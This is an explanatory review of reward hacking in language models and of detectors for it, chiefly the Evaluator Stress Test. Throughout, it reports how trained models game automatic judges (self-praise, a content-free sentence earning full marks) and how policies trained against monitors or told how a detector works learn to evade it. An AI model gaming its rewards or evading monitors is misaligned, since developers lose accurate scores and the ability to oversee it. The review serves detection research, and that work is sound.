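# How models can evade gaming detectors they know about, and how far layered defences restore detection

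## Gaming detectors, and what it means for a model to know one

A gaming detector is a test that flags an AI model's outputs when they earn a high score from an automatic evaluator without being any better. Developers want such tests because they train and compare language models largely on automatic scores, since people are too slow and expensive to grade everything a model writes. The automatic evaluator is called the judge. It may be a reward model, which is a network that predicts how people would rate an answer, or a second language model that grades against written criteria (a rubric). The model being trained or tested is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action.

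Gaming is also called reward hacking, specification gaming or proxy gaming. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, define it as a systematic rise in the judge's average score without a matching rise in what the judge is meant to measure. Their detector, the Evaluator Stress Test, changes an output's format and content separately and compares how each change affects the judge's score. They also tested it on models that knew about the test and tried to evade it. This setting is much harder, and a detector's accuracy on models that have never encountered it can be a poor guide to its accuracy here.

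### Why training leads a policy to its judge's mistakes

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

J = r + B + ε

Here r is the real quality of the answer, B is the judge's bias (towards length or flattery, for example) and ε is random noise. Training generates many answers and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, using only the score J. Noise changes from one answer to the next, so the model can't learn to exploit it, but bias is consistent. If the judge gives a small bonus to answers that praise themselves, training reinforces self-praise just as it would better reasoning, and on a hard task self-praise is much easier to produce. In these terms, gaming means that average B rises while average r stays flat or falls.

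To observe this, Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against a judge they had deliberately biased, which gave a fixed bonus for one quirk at a time. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to exploit the bonus. On medical questions, it adopted blessing phrases after about 68 training steps and self-praise after about 460. The difference seems to depend on how often a quirk already appears in good answers. Early in training, self-praise was rarer in good answers than in bad ones, so ordinary progress on the task did not make it more common.

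Real judges have biases that nobody planted. In tests reported in *HARVE* (2026), eight open reward models scored a good answer above a gamed one in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but one model did so in only 21% of pairs for one type of gaming, where chance would give 50%. Optimisation makes the problem worse, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Strong training pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were scarce in the judge's training data, where the judge's scores are least reliable.

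In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. Its reward was the score from a process reward model, which grades a solution step by step instead of checking only the final answer. With the Skywork grader, the score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 out of 1, while the share of problems solved never rose above 3–4%. With a grader from the Qwen family, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. By then the policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This earned full marks because that grader scores a solution by its worst step, and the sentence contains no mathematics that could be marked wrong.

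A model this small would solve few AIME problems however it was trained, so its low accuracy proves little by itself. The more important result is that the scores rose so far while accuracy stayed low. To find out what the Skywork grader was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording cut it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from phrasing. The other 57% survived rewording, but given the low accuracy, it is very unlikely to reflect skill either.

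An earlier check by the same researchers had suggested the opposite. When they reworded ordinary solutions, most scores from the Qwen grader and a larger version of the Skywork grader changed by less than 0.1. The versions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a judge can pass a style test on ordinary text and still have a style-related flaw that a model will find during training.

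### The detectors in use

The rewording check is a small perturbation test, which changes an output in a way that should not affect its quality and measures whether the score moves anyway. The Evaluator Stress Test is a test of this kind. Such a test needs only the policy's outputs and the judge, not access to the policy's internals. It misses any gaming that survives the change, as that 57% did. Where people still rate a sample of outputs, a developer can also use correlation tracking, which monitors whether the judge's scores and the human ratings are drifting apart.

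Classifiers learn from labelled examples of gaming and honest work. Some use the text, including word statistics or features of the code, such as edits to a test file. Others, often called probes, use activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it writes. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of gaming, then trained simple classifiers to tell the two copies' activations apart. These classifiers estimate at each token whether the model is gaming, before the answer is finished.

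In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a detector that combines activations with features of the finished code. Given one shortcut and one honest attempt at the same programming problem, it ranked the shortcut as more suspicious 99.7% of the time. The policy in that test had no incentive to hide shortcuts, because its prompts openly allowed them.

A language model can also serve as the detector if its prompt describes what gaming looks like. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this on 517 coding transcripts covering 54 kinds of exploit. GPT-5.2, the best model of January 2026, scored 45% when it read transcripts singly and 63% when it could compare several, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Those models are now well behind the frontier, but the advantage of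 comparison may still hold for newer models, because much gaming is noticeable only when compared with normal work.

Agents that investigate training records take this further. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave a language-model agent the logs of their six gamed runs, stripped of anything that revealed the planted bias. The agent compares early outputs with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often it occurs and narrows down the step at which it took hold. The best version of the agent placed the onset inside the reference interval in four runs and was off by five and six steps in the other two. Two fixed monitors that examined training steps in isolation raised no alarm in three of the six runs, since a single answer that ends with a blessing, for example, looks harmless. Each run had only one planted bias, whereas real training logs may contain several.

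When a detector of any type runs during training, researchers usually call it a monitor.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are gaming. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are gaming, and a detector flags 80 of them along with 45 of the 900 honest outputs. Its recall, the share of gaming outputs it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of honest outputs it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 80 of 125, or 64%. The base rate, the share of all outputs that are gaming, is 10%.

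Precision is the misleading measure, because it depends on the base rate of gaming as well as on the detector. If only 20 of the 1,000 outputs were gaming, the same detector, with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, would flag 16 of them and 49 honest outputs. Its precision would fall to about 25%, even though no model had evaded it. Low base rates are realistic. Jiang and colleagues found shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts when the prompts didn't invite them. At that rate, about one in eight flags from the detector in the table would be correct.

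A high base rate of hacking can similarly make a detector look better than it is. One monitor in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) read prompts written by an automatic optimiser and flagged those that spelled out a hack. In one setting it flagged 603 of 632 prompts, and 95% of those led to hacking at least a fifth of the time. But it also flagged 30 of the 56 prompts that fell below that threshold, a false positive rate of 54%. Its precision was high because almost all the prompts met the threshold, so even flagging nearly everything produced few false alarms relative to correct flags.

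Most detectors produce a score and flag outputs that score above a chosen threshold. A common method is to set the threshold to give a fixed false positive rate on honest outputs, then measure recall. This makes detectors comparable, but recall still depends on which gaming outputs they are tested on. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a language-model monitor with its threshold set at a 2% false positive rate caught 86% of one model's coding hacks and 61% of those by a group of models with different training.

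All four numbers also depend on what counts as gaming. If an agent deletes a failing test but still fails another one, Jiang and colleagues label the attempt as gaming. In a benchmark that counts only successful exploits, flagging that attempt would be a false alarm.

### Ways of knowing a detector

Computer security classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to query the system, and gray-box covers everything in between. These terms suit an outside human attacker better than a policy in training. People also use them to describe how much of the policy a monitor can read. It therefore helps to specify how the policy learns about the detector.

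A prompt or training document may explain to a model that a test exists and how it works. This gives the model the principle, but perhaps not the threshold, the exact perturbations or any practice at evading them. That can be much less than NIST means by "white-box", even when an experimenter uses the label.

The policy, or an attacker working through it, may be able to query the detector repeatedly, revising its submission after each result. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a similar attacker from the neighbouring field of jailbreaking, a language model that writes a prompt, reads the defended model's reply and rewrites the prompt. It needs no access to the internals of the model or its defences, and it learns where the defence fails, though not necessarily why.

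An optimiser with access to the detector's parameters can calculate, rather than guess, which small change will lower the detector's score. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) replayed 553 labelled responses through policies before and after training, so the text stayed the same and only the activations changed. After training that used a monitor only to adjust the reward, the two monitors tested still flagged nearly all the gaming responses. After training that optimised the policy directly through the monitor, none of the four monitor designs tested raised any alarms in any of the three repeats.

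The remaining route uses the word "know" in its least ordinary sense, because training rewards and penalises the policy through the detector but nobody tells it that a detector exists. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B in this way and found that it learned to evade accurate monitors. Their coding runs lasted 400 steps with 256 outputs a step, so the monitor's verdict affected each policy's reward on roughly 100,000 attempts. What the policy learns is stored in its weights as a habit of writing one way rather than another, and it may be unable to state any of it.

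These routes can't be ranked from weak to strong. A policy with a full written description of the detector and no practice may be worse at evading it than one with no description and 100,000 graded attempts. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that a model knew about the detector unless they are also told how it knew.

### Static and adaptive attacks

Attacks also differ in whether they are tailored to the detector. Those that are tailored to it are called adaptive, and the rest are static. A policy trained only against a judge is static with respect to a detector it has never been exposed to, however much it has adapted to the judge. NIST includes adaptive attacks in its white-box category, but an attacker can adapt without white-box access. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the adaptive attackers were black-box.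 They tried to plant instructions in material that a model would read, observed the outcome and revised their attempts. On one model, the most successful static attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack.

The distinction became standard in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a classifier err. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got round thirteen published defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) had similar success against twelve defences for language models, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. Adaptive tests therefore vary in strength, and passing one shows only that a detector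 withstood those particular attackers and the effort they made.

When no single detector is reliable, the usual response is defence in depth, which means using several protections together so that one can catch what another misses. For example, a perturbation test might run alongside a probe and a periodic comparison with human ratings. How much the combination helps depends on how independent their mistakes are.

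## How the Evaluator Stress Test finds gaming

Akter and colleagues' detector is already a small layered defence, combining a perturbation test with correlation tracking and a check on the model's reasoning. The perturbation test is the new component and gives the whole detector its name. It checks whether any of an answer's score comes from layout. If an answer earns 8 out of 10 as a bulleted list with headers but only 5 in plain paragraphs, the layout was worth three points.

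Language models acting as judges reward layout. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five language models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the markup that produces headers, bullets and bold type. Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. Four of the judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four most biased judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. All five models are now old, and newer judges may be less biased.

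### Ten variants of each output

For each output, the perturbation test produces five format variants and five content variants. A format variant turns paragraphs into bullets, removes headers or otherwise changes the markdown, and keeps the length within 5% so that an effect of length doesn't pass for an effect of format. A content variant paraphrases the text or extracts its key information while keeping the layout. The judge scores all ten, which gives two sensitivities:

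Δfmt = J(y) − the average score of the format variants

Δcnt = J(y) − the average score of the content variants

Here y is the original output and J(y) is the judge's score for it. A positive value means the changed output scored lower than the original.

The comparison makes sense only if a format variant keeps the meaning of the original, so every variant must pass two automatic checks. The first uses Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a text into a vector, and requires a similarity above 0.85 between the vectors of the variant and the original. The second uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, and requires a probability above 0.7 in both directions. Summaries must also keep most of the people, places and other entities named in the original. About 94% of format variants and 92% of content variants pass. People who reviewed 100 variants of each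 type agreed that the meaning was the same in 87% of cases.

Stricter checks make the detector more cautious, as these results from Akter and colleagues show:

| Similarity and entailment required | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.6 | 68.2% | 82.1% | 14.8% |
| 0.85 and 0.7 | 74.2% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 80.1% | 71.3% | 3.1% |

The direction is believable, but the 68% precision reported for the loosest checks is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. About 17% of the labelled outputs were gaming. At that base rate, a recall of 82.1% and a false positive rate of 14.8% give a precision of about 53%.

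Some domains don't need such checks because the variants are equivalent by construction. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a test for logic puzzles in which a model must work out a rule for which trains are eastbound. When the test renames the trains, a real rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car", still works, but an answer that just names the eastbound trains fails. Ordinary prose allows no such exact transformation, and the similarity and entailment models can miss a change in meaning. Akter and colleagues found 23 cases in which a variant passed both checks although human raters saw that its meaning had changed. In those cases, the correlation between the Evaluator Stress Test's scores and the human labels fell to 0.31.

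A variant may also keep its meaning and still differ in unintended ways. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change only one attribute of each film review, but it also corrected typos. In one case, GPT-4o was told to change only whether the review began with a vowel, and a reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the review back, so the rise had come from the corrected spelling. *RATE* therefore compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both texts have had the same clean-up, whereas the Evaluator Stress Test compares the original with single rewrites. If a language model makes the variants, its editing habits will affect both sensitivities, and a clumsy answer may well score higher after any rewrite.

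It is also unclear what the content variants measure. Akter and colleagues define content sensitivity as the change in score when the quality of the content changes and the format doesn't, but the content variants have to pass the same checks for unchanged meaning. A faithful paraphrase is about as good as the original, so a judge that tracks quality should give it about the same score, and Δcnt should be close to zero for both honest and gamed outputs. Extracting the key information could lower the quality, but an extract rarely entails the full text, so the entailment check should reject many of these variants. The Evaluator Stress Test also counts a fall in score after rewording in the output's favour, whereas Tiwari and colleagues took it as a sign of gaming.

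### One number from two sensitivities

The test combines the sensitivities into a single statistic:

G = Δfmt / (Δfmt + Δcnt + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Akter and colleagues describe G as a number between 0 and 1, where a higher value means that format explains more of the score. They chose a threshold of 0.6 to maximise F1 on separate validation data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is high only when both are. When both sensitivities are positive, the test therefore flags an output if Δfmt is more than about 1.5 times Δcnt.

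The paper gives two examples. One is a clear, concise summary that the judge scored 8.1 out of 10 and people scored 7.9. Its sensitivities were 0.08 for format and 0.15 for content, so G is 0.08 / 0.23, or about 0.35, and the test passes it. The other is a repetitive text with many bullets and headers, which the judge scored 8.2 and people scored only 5.1. Its sensitivities were 0.31 for format and −0.12 for content, so G is 0.31 / 0.19, or about 1.63. The test correctly flags this output, but the value is well outside G's intended range.

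The cause is the negative content sensitivity, which means that the paraphrases scored higher than the original. That is quite plausible for a repetitive text, since a paraphrase may trim the repetition. But G behaves badly once either sensitivity is negative. Only the top row of this table comes from Akter and colleagues, and the others are invented:

| Δfmt | Δcnt | G | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
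| 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 | Yes |
| 0.31 | −0.30 | 31 | Yes |
| 0.31 | −0.32 | −31 | No |
| −0.31 | 0.12 | 1.63 | Yes |

When Δcnt falls from −0.30 to −0.32, G changes from 31 to −31 and the flag disappears, although layout matters exactly as much as before. Reversing both signs leaves G unchanged, so an output that loses points for its layout and gains them for its content gets the same 1.63 as the gaming example.

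This also affects the summarisation results. Akter and colleagues report that format changes such as adding bullets and headers *raised* scores by 0.23 on average, while paraphrasing lowered them by 0.08, and they take this as evidence of format exploitation. By their own definitions, Δfmt is then −0.23 and Δcnt is 0.08. These averages give a G of about 1.53, but only because the numerator and denominator are both negative. If adding bullets raises a score, the judge rewards bullets, but it doesn't follow that the policy had already exploited this.

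Epidemiologists use a ratio of the same form. To find out how much of smoking's effect on insulin levels runs through body weight, they can divide the indirect effect by the total effect. Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues (2021) call this ratio the proportion mediated in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*. It has no sensible interpretation when the effects have opposite signs, so *manymome*, a package for the statistical language R, computes it only when all the effects share a sign. Under that rule, G would have no value in the gaming example, and a developer would have to look at the two sensitivities separately, which would probably be an improvement. Looking at them separately would also help with tiny effects, since sensitivities of 0.003 and 0.001 give a G of 0.75 unless ε is large enough to matter.

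### The claimed guarantee

Akter and colleagues also offer a theorem, which they describe as the first formal link between this kind of sensitivity and a real gap between score and quality. Write H(y) for the true quality of an output, as people would rate it. If G exceeds the threshold τ, then according to the theorem, on average,

J(y) − H(y) ≥ τ / (1 − τ) × Δcnt − δ

Here δ is the most that a valid variant can differ from the original in true quality, which the paper puts at 0.15 or less. The full version also subtracts a term for mistakes by the automatic checks. With τ at 0.6, the fraction is 1.5, so a flag would guarantee that the judge overrates the output by at least 1.5 × Δcnt − 0.15.

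The proof begins by rearranging G > τ into Δfmt > 1.5 × Δcnt, ignoring ε. This already requires the denominator of G to be positive. The proof then brings in a reformatted version of the output, y′, and in effect splits the gap into three:

J(y) − H(y) = [J(y) − J(y′)] + [J(y′) − H(y′)] + [H(y′) − H(y)]

The bracket J(y) − J(y′) averages to Δfmt. The bracket H(y′) − H(y) can't fall below −δ, because reformatting barely changes the true quality. The bound then follows only if the remaining term, J(y′) − H(y′), is zero or more, meaning that the judge doesn't score the reformatted output below its true quality. Akter and colleagues assume that valid variants preserve quality and that the checks seldom err, but neither assumption implies that this term is zero or more.

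The test can flag an honest answer that the judge has underrated. Suppose the answer has a true quality of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a harsh judge gives it 0.8 as written, 0.5 without its headers and 0.65 when paraphrased. Then Δfmt is 0.3, Δcnt is 0.15 and G is 0.67, so the test flags the answer. The theorem implies that the judge has overrated it by at least 0.075, but the judge has underrated it by 0.1. Real judges could behave like this. A judge that prefers markdown may be giving too much credit to markdown or too little to plain prose, and Soumik's comparisons can't show which.

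Adding the missing condition repairs the proof but makes G unnecessary. If the judge never underrates the reformatted version, the gap between score and quality is at least Δfmt − δ, whatever the value of Δcnt. For the gaming example, this gives 0.31 − 0.15 = 0.16, if the sensitivities are on the same scale as δ. The theorem's bound for that example is 1.5 × (−0.12) − 0.15 = −0.33, which doesn't guarantee that the score exceeds the quality. The theorem's bound is positive only when Δcnt is above 0.1, and the outputs that look most like gaming tend to have a low or negative Δcnt.

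So the theorem gives little reason to trust a flag, and the evidence for the test has to come from its measured accuracy. Most of those measurements are for the full detector, which combines the test with two other components.

### Correlation tracking and reasoning validity

The correlation tracker raises an alarm when the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings falls by more than the average drop seen during calibration plus two standard deviations. Akter and colleagues used DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, to train models to write summaries. Over ten checkpoints, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 0.79 to 0.58 with Llama-3-70B. The alarm came at checkpoint 4 for GPT-4 and checkpoint 3 for Llama. Across all their conditions, they report that it came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed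 a decline in quality, defined as a human win rate below 50%.

It is unclear how the tracker would do this in live use. Akter and colleagues' protocol reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration and allows no alarms during them, which would have ruled out both of those alarms. It also specifies a window of 50 checkpoints, five times the length of the experimental runs. It calls for 100 human-labelled samples at the start, but later audits are mostly optional. Updating a correlation with human ratings requires new ratings, so a developer who wanted this early warning would probably have to pay for a steady supply of them.

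The reasoning detector checks whether a model's final answers become more accurate while its reasoning becomes less valid. Akter and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, by rewarding only its final answers, and the detector identified invalid reasoning with an F1 of 0.711. They say that the detector analyses the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. They do not explain how it decides whether a step is valid, so other researchers would struggle to rebuild it.

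Akter and colleagues use Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples, to turn each detector's raw score into a probability of gaming. They then combine the three detectors' results by vote. The scaling matters because the raw scores aren't comparable. A drop in correlation of 0.15 and a G of 0.7 are in different units, and the first describes a stretch of training while the second describes a single output.

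They call the resulting probabilities well calibrated and report a Brier score of 0.18. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 for gaming, 0 for honest work), so lower is better. Predicting 17% for every output, when 17% of outputs are gaming, would score 0.14. If the 0.18 comes from a set with a similar share of gaming, the detector's probabilities are worse than that constant guess, though it may still be good at ranking outputs from less to more suspicious.

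### Results without an attack

The main experiment covered four tasks: summarising posts, following instructions, handling unsafe requests and answering questions at length with citations. For each task, Akter and colleagues trained two sizes of model, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, by two methods, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback, against two judges, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, which made 32 conditions in all. Three people labelled 1,200 outputs, 300 for each task, and found gaming in about 17% of them. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Akter and colleagues' *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) confirms that they didn't publish the full instructions to the raters. Those instructions matter a good deal, because the raters had to decide when a header stops being helpful and becomes gaming.

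Akter and colleagues report two different overall results. The abstract gives a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% (F1 0.763), while the comparison with other methods gives 71.7% and 75.2% (F1 0.734). The lower figures are more likely to be the true overall result. The higher figures are identical to those for one condition, in which the smaller model learned to summarise through DPO with GPT-4 as its judge. They are also the best of the eight results listed by task and judge, which average about 72% precision and 76% recall.

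A difference in threshold doesn't explain the two versions. One passage pairs the lower figures with a threshold of 0.5 and the higher figures with 0.6, but recall can't rise when a threshold becomes stricter, and other results pair the lower figures with 0.6 as well. The discrepancy is only about three points, but the higher pair is also the baseline for the test in which models knew about the detector, so the discrepancy affects how much the detector's performance appears to fall in that test.

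The results for single conditions need even more caution. If the 1,200 labels were spread evenly, each condition would have about 38 labelled outputs, of which six or seven would be gaming. One extra miss would lower recall by about 15 points. Yet all 32 recall figures lie between 72.5% and 80.1%. Figures from samples this small should vary far more, so it is hard to see how each one could have been measured separately on its own condition's labels.

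Even by the lower overall figures, the full detector did better than the simpler methods that Akter and colleagues tried on the same outputs. Its F1 was 0.734, compared with 0.534 for a detector based only on length and 0.687 for one based on disagreement among several reward models. Removing the perturbation test lowered the full detector's F1 to 0.694, a bigger loss than removing correlation tracking (0.706) or the reasoning detector (0.714). The set had only about 205 gaming outputs, which puts the standard error on recall alone at around three points, so the ranking of the three components is not very reliable.

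Nearly all of the perturbation test's contribution came from the format variants. Without them, F1 was 0.696, hardly better than with no perturbation test, whereas dropping the content variants only reduced it to 0.717. This is roughly what we would expect if a paraphrase reveals little about quality. It also fits the kind of gaming the test was designed to catch. The test provides little evidence of gaming that doesn't depend on format, such as confident invention.

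Akter and colleagues checked whether they had tuned the detector to a few particular edits by testing it on three kinds of change they had not used in development: switching between formal and casual language, reordering sentences that don't depend on one another, and adding or removing connectives such as "however". With the threshold still at 0.6, F1 fell only from 0.734 to 0.709, and using the old and new changes together raised it to 0.748. The detector also performed similarly on two other model families without retuning, with an F1 of 0.741 on Mistral-7B and 0.727 on Qwen-2-7B. This is the best evidence that the test detects something general about how judges respond to style. However, none of these policies had any reason to make their outputs robust to such changes.

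Gaming was somewhat more common with GPT-4 as the judge than with Llama-3-70B (19.2% against 16.8% on summaries). Akter and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 has stronger preferences about format. Soumik found the reverse for later models from the same two families, with a markdown bias of 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B. Both could be right, since the versions differ, but the format explanation needs a direct test.

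The reinforcement-learning half applies the same idea to agents that play games or control simulated robots. There the perturbations alter features such as the simulation's physics, so that a score that depends on a bug drops sharply. The reported precision is 78.4% and recall is 81.7%, on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 environments and five training algorithms. These figures are not evidence for the perturbation test, because they first appeared in a version of the paper that didn't include it. That version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* by Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), was posted in July 2025 and reports the same precision and recall on the same episodes for six specialised detectors. Akter and colleagues revised it under its present title in January 2026. One of the six detectors compares the programmed reward with a direct measure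 of the true objective, such as whether the agent finishes a race instead of circling for points. Developers of language models rarely have such a measure.

Akter and colleagues also used the detector while training language models. When it flagged more than a tenth of a batch, they cut the scores of the offending outputs by 20%, switched between judges at random or filtered out the flagged samples. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the model's answers rose from 52.1% to 60.4%. Extra computation without the detector gave 54.2%, and extra filtering without it gave 53.8%, so the improvement didn't come from additional effort alone. But the score cut, a penalty on formatting, reached 60.4% on its own, the same as all the interventions together. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from detecting gaming and how much from simply rewarding bullets and headers less.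 A control that applied the penalty throughout training, with no detector to decide when, would help separate the two.

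## What happened when models were told how the test works, and what the lost precision means

The policies in those experiments had no information about the detector, so they had no reason to hide anything from it. In an appendix, Akter and colleagues describe fine-tuning models with access to descriptions of the Evaluator Stress Test. They instructed these models to keep gaming the judge while staying stable under the test's perturbations, so that a change of layout would no longer lower an answer's score. They call this white-box evasion, using the term more loosely than NIST does.

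The same appendix covers two easier situations. In the first, Akter and colleagues tested models trained to game one judge by running the detector with the other judge. In the second, they ran the detector on outputs that had genuinely improved, to see how often it wrongly flagged them as gaming.

| Test | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 74.2% | 78.6% | 5.1% |
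| Models told how the detector works | 65.9% | 68.7% | 12.3% |
| Trained to game GPT-4, scored by Llama-3-70B | 71.2% | 73.4% | 6.8% |
| Trained to game Llama-3-70B, scored by GPT-4 | 72.8% | 75.1% | 5.9% |
| Honest improvements | – | – | 3.2% |

When the models knew about the test, precision fell by 8.3 points and recall by 9.9. Akter and colleagues stress that the detector still flagged 68.7% of the gaming, which they describe as robustness. But the false positive rate rose to 2.4 times its earlier level.

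The baseline false positive rate is in doubt, because elsewhere the paper gives 6.2% with the same precision and recall. It is also unclear whether the attack figures describe the perturbation test alone or the full detector. The text attributes them to the perturbation test, but the baseline is the one the paper gives for the full detector. If the full detector produced both rows, correlation tracking and the reasoning check were running during the attack and did not prevent the fall.

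The judge-transfer tests measure how well the detector works when the judge in use differs from the one the model learned to exploit. They don't test evasion, because those models had learned only about a judge. The losses are small, and part of them may be unrelated to transfer. With Llama-3-70B as the judge throughout, the detector ordinarily reached 71.8% precision and 75.3% recall on summaries. If the transfer test also used summaries, switching from GPT-4 to Llama lowered precision by only 0.6 points and recall by only 1.9.

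The 3.2% for honest improvements is reassuring about answers whose content got better, but that is how Akter and colleagues describe this set, so the figure is weaker evidence about answers that improved through their layout. They note that a model that adds useful headers on instruction-following tasks may really be improving. A test based on layout should make most of its mistakes there.

### Gaming that survives reformatting

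The perturbation test can detect only the gaming that its changes disturb. Reformatting an answer removes the part of the judge's bias that depends on layout. But if the judge gives extra credit for a confident tone, the reformatted answer keeps both the tone and the extra credit, so Δfmt is about zero, and G usually is too.

Akter and colleagues measured this limit on 450 outputs that people had confirmed as gaming: 150 confident hallucinations, 150 cases of sycophantic agreement and 150 answers with fabricated citations. The perturbation test caught 14.2% of the hallucinations, 11.7% of the sycophantic answers and 18.3% of the fabricated citations, compared with 76.4% of the gaming that did depend on layout. Correlation tracking caught far more of these three types, which is the reason to layer detectors. If the perturbation test's false alarm rate is 5.1%, it flags sycophantic answers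 a little over twice as often as honest ones, but if the rate is 12.3%, a flag is no evidence of sycophancy.

More perturbations would help with some of this. A developer who suspects that the judge rewards a confident tone could add variants in a flatter tone. But somebody has to think of the bias first, and variants that preserve meaning cannot expose some types of gaming. For example, removing a fabricated citation changes what an answer claims, so the checks for unchanged meaning ought to reject that variant.

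The attacked models seem to have made little use of this gap. If the attack figures are for the perturbation test alone, and the models evaded it only by switching from gaming that depends on layout to gaming that doesn't, a recall of 68.7% would mean that only about one gaming output in eight had switched. A complete switch would push recall below 20%.

### How strong the attack was

*Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial images, describes a serious white-box test as one where the attacker knows the detector's decision rule and optimises to fool the classifier and escape the detector at the same time. Detectors that look effective against attacks on the classifier alone can fail when the attacker also optimises against the detector's score.

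The attack on the Evaluator Stress Test was much weaker. A description of the test gives a model the rule that its score should not depend on layout, but not the judge's scores for each variant of a particular answer, which determine G. Akter and colleagues don't describe training the models against G or letting them submit an answer, see the result and try again. They also don't explain what the fine-tuning rewarded, how long it lasted, or which of their models and tasks it covered. An instruction to stay invariant may have changed the models' style more than their gaming.

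*Learning to Verify* also asks researchers to report how often the attack succeeded, so that a detector doesn't look strong merely because the attack was weak. Here, an attack would succeed if an answer escaped the detector and still earned an inflated score. An evasive answer that loses its inflated score is a much smaller problem, because training would then do little to reinforce it. Akter and colleagues report how much gaming got past the detector, but not how much the judge still inflated the scores of those answers.

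Nasr and colleagues warn that building a robust defence is deceptively easy when the attackers are static or have little computing power. They want defences tested against attackers who adapt to each one and scale up their search. By that standard, 68.7% is probably closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of recall against a model that has practised evading detection.

Akter and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals for these tests, which matters when the differences are only eight or ten points. If each row of the table rests on 300 outputs, the number they labelled for each task, the fall in precision would be about one standard error and the fall in recall only slightly more, so either could easily be chance. The rise in false positives would be nearly three standard errors. With 1,200 outputs a row, all three changes would be at least two standard errors. The rise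 in false positives is therefore the most secure of the three results, although Akter and colleagues emphasise the other two more.

They also report only one round. A developer who discovered such an attack would retune the detector, and the policy might then adapt again. Knowing where recall settles after several rounds would be more useful than knowing how far it falls in the first.

### Separating the detector from the base rate

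The fall in precision from 74.2% to 65.9% looks modest, but it mixes the change in the detector with any change in the base rate. A little algebra separates the two. Take N outputs, of which a share π are gaming. The detector correctly flags recall × π × N of them and wrongly flags false positive rate × (1 − π) × N. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives the odds that a flag is right:

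precision / (1 − precision) = (recall / false positive rate) × π / (1 − π)

The ratio of recall to the false positive rate is the likelihood ratio of a flag. It measures how strongly a flag points to gaming, regardless of the base rate. The last term is the odds of gaming before anyone runs the detector. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) derives an equivalent formula and uses it to predict how a classifier's precision will change with the proportion of positive cases.

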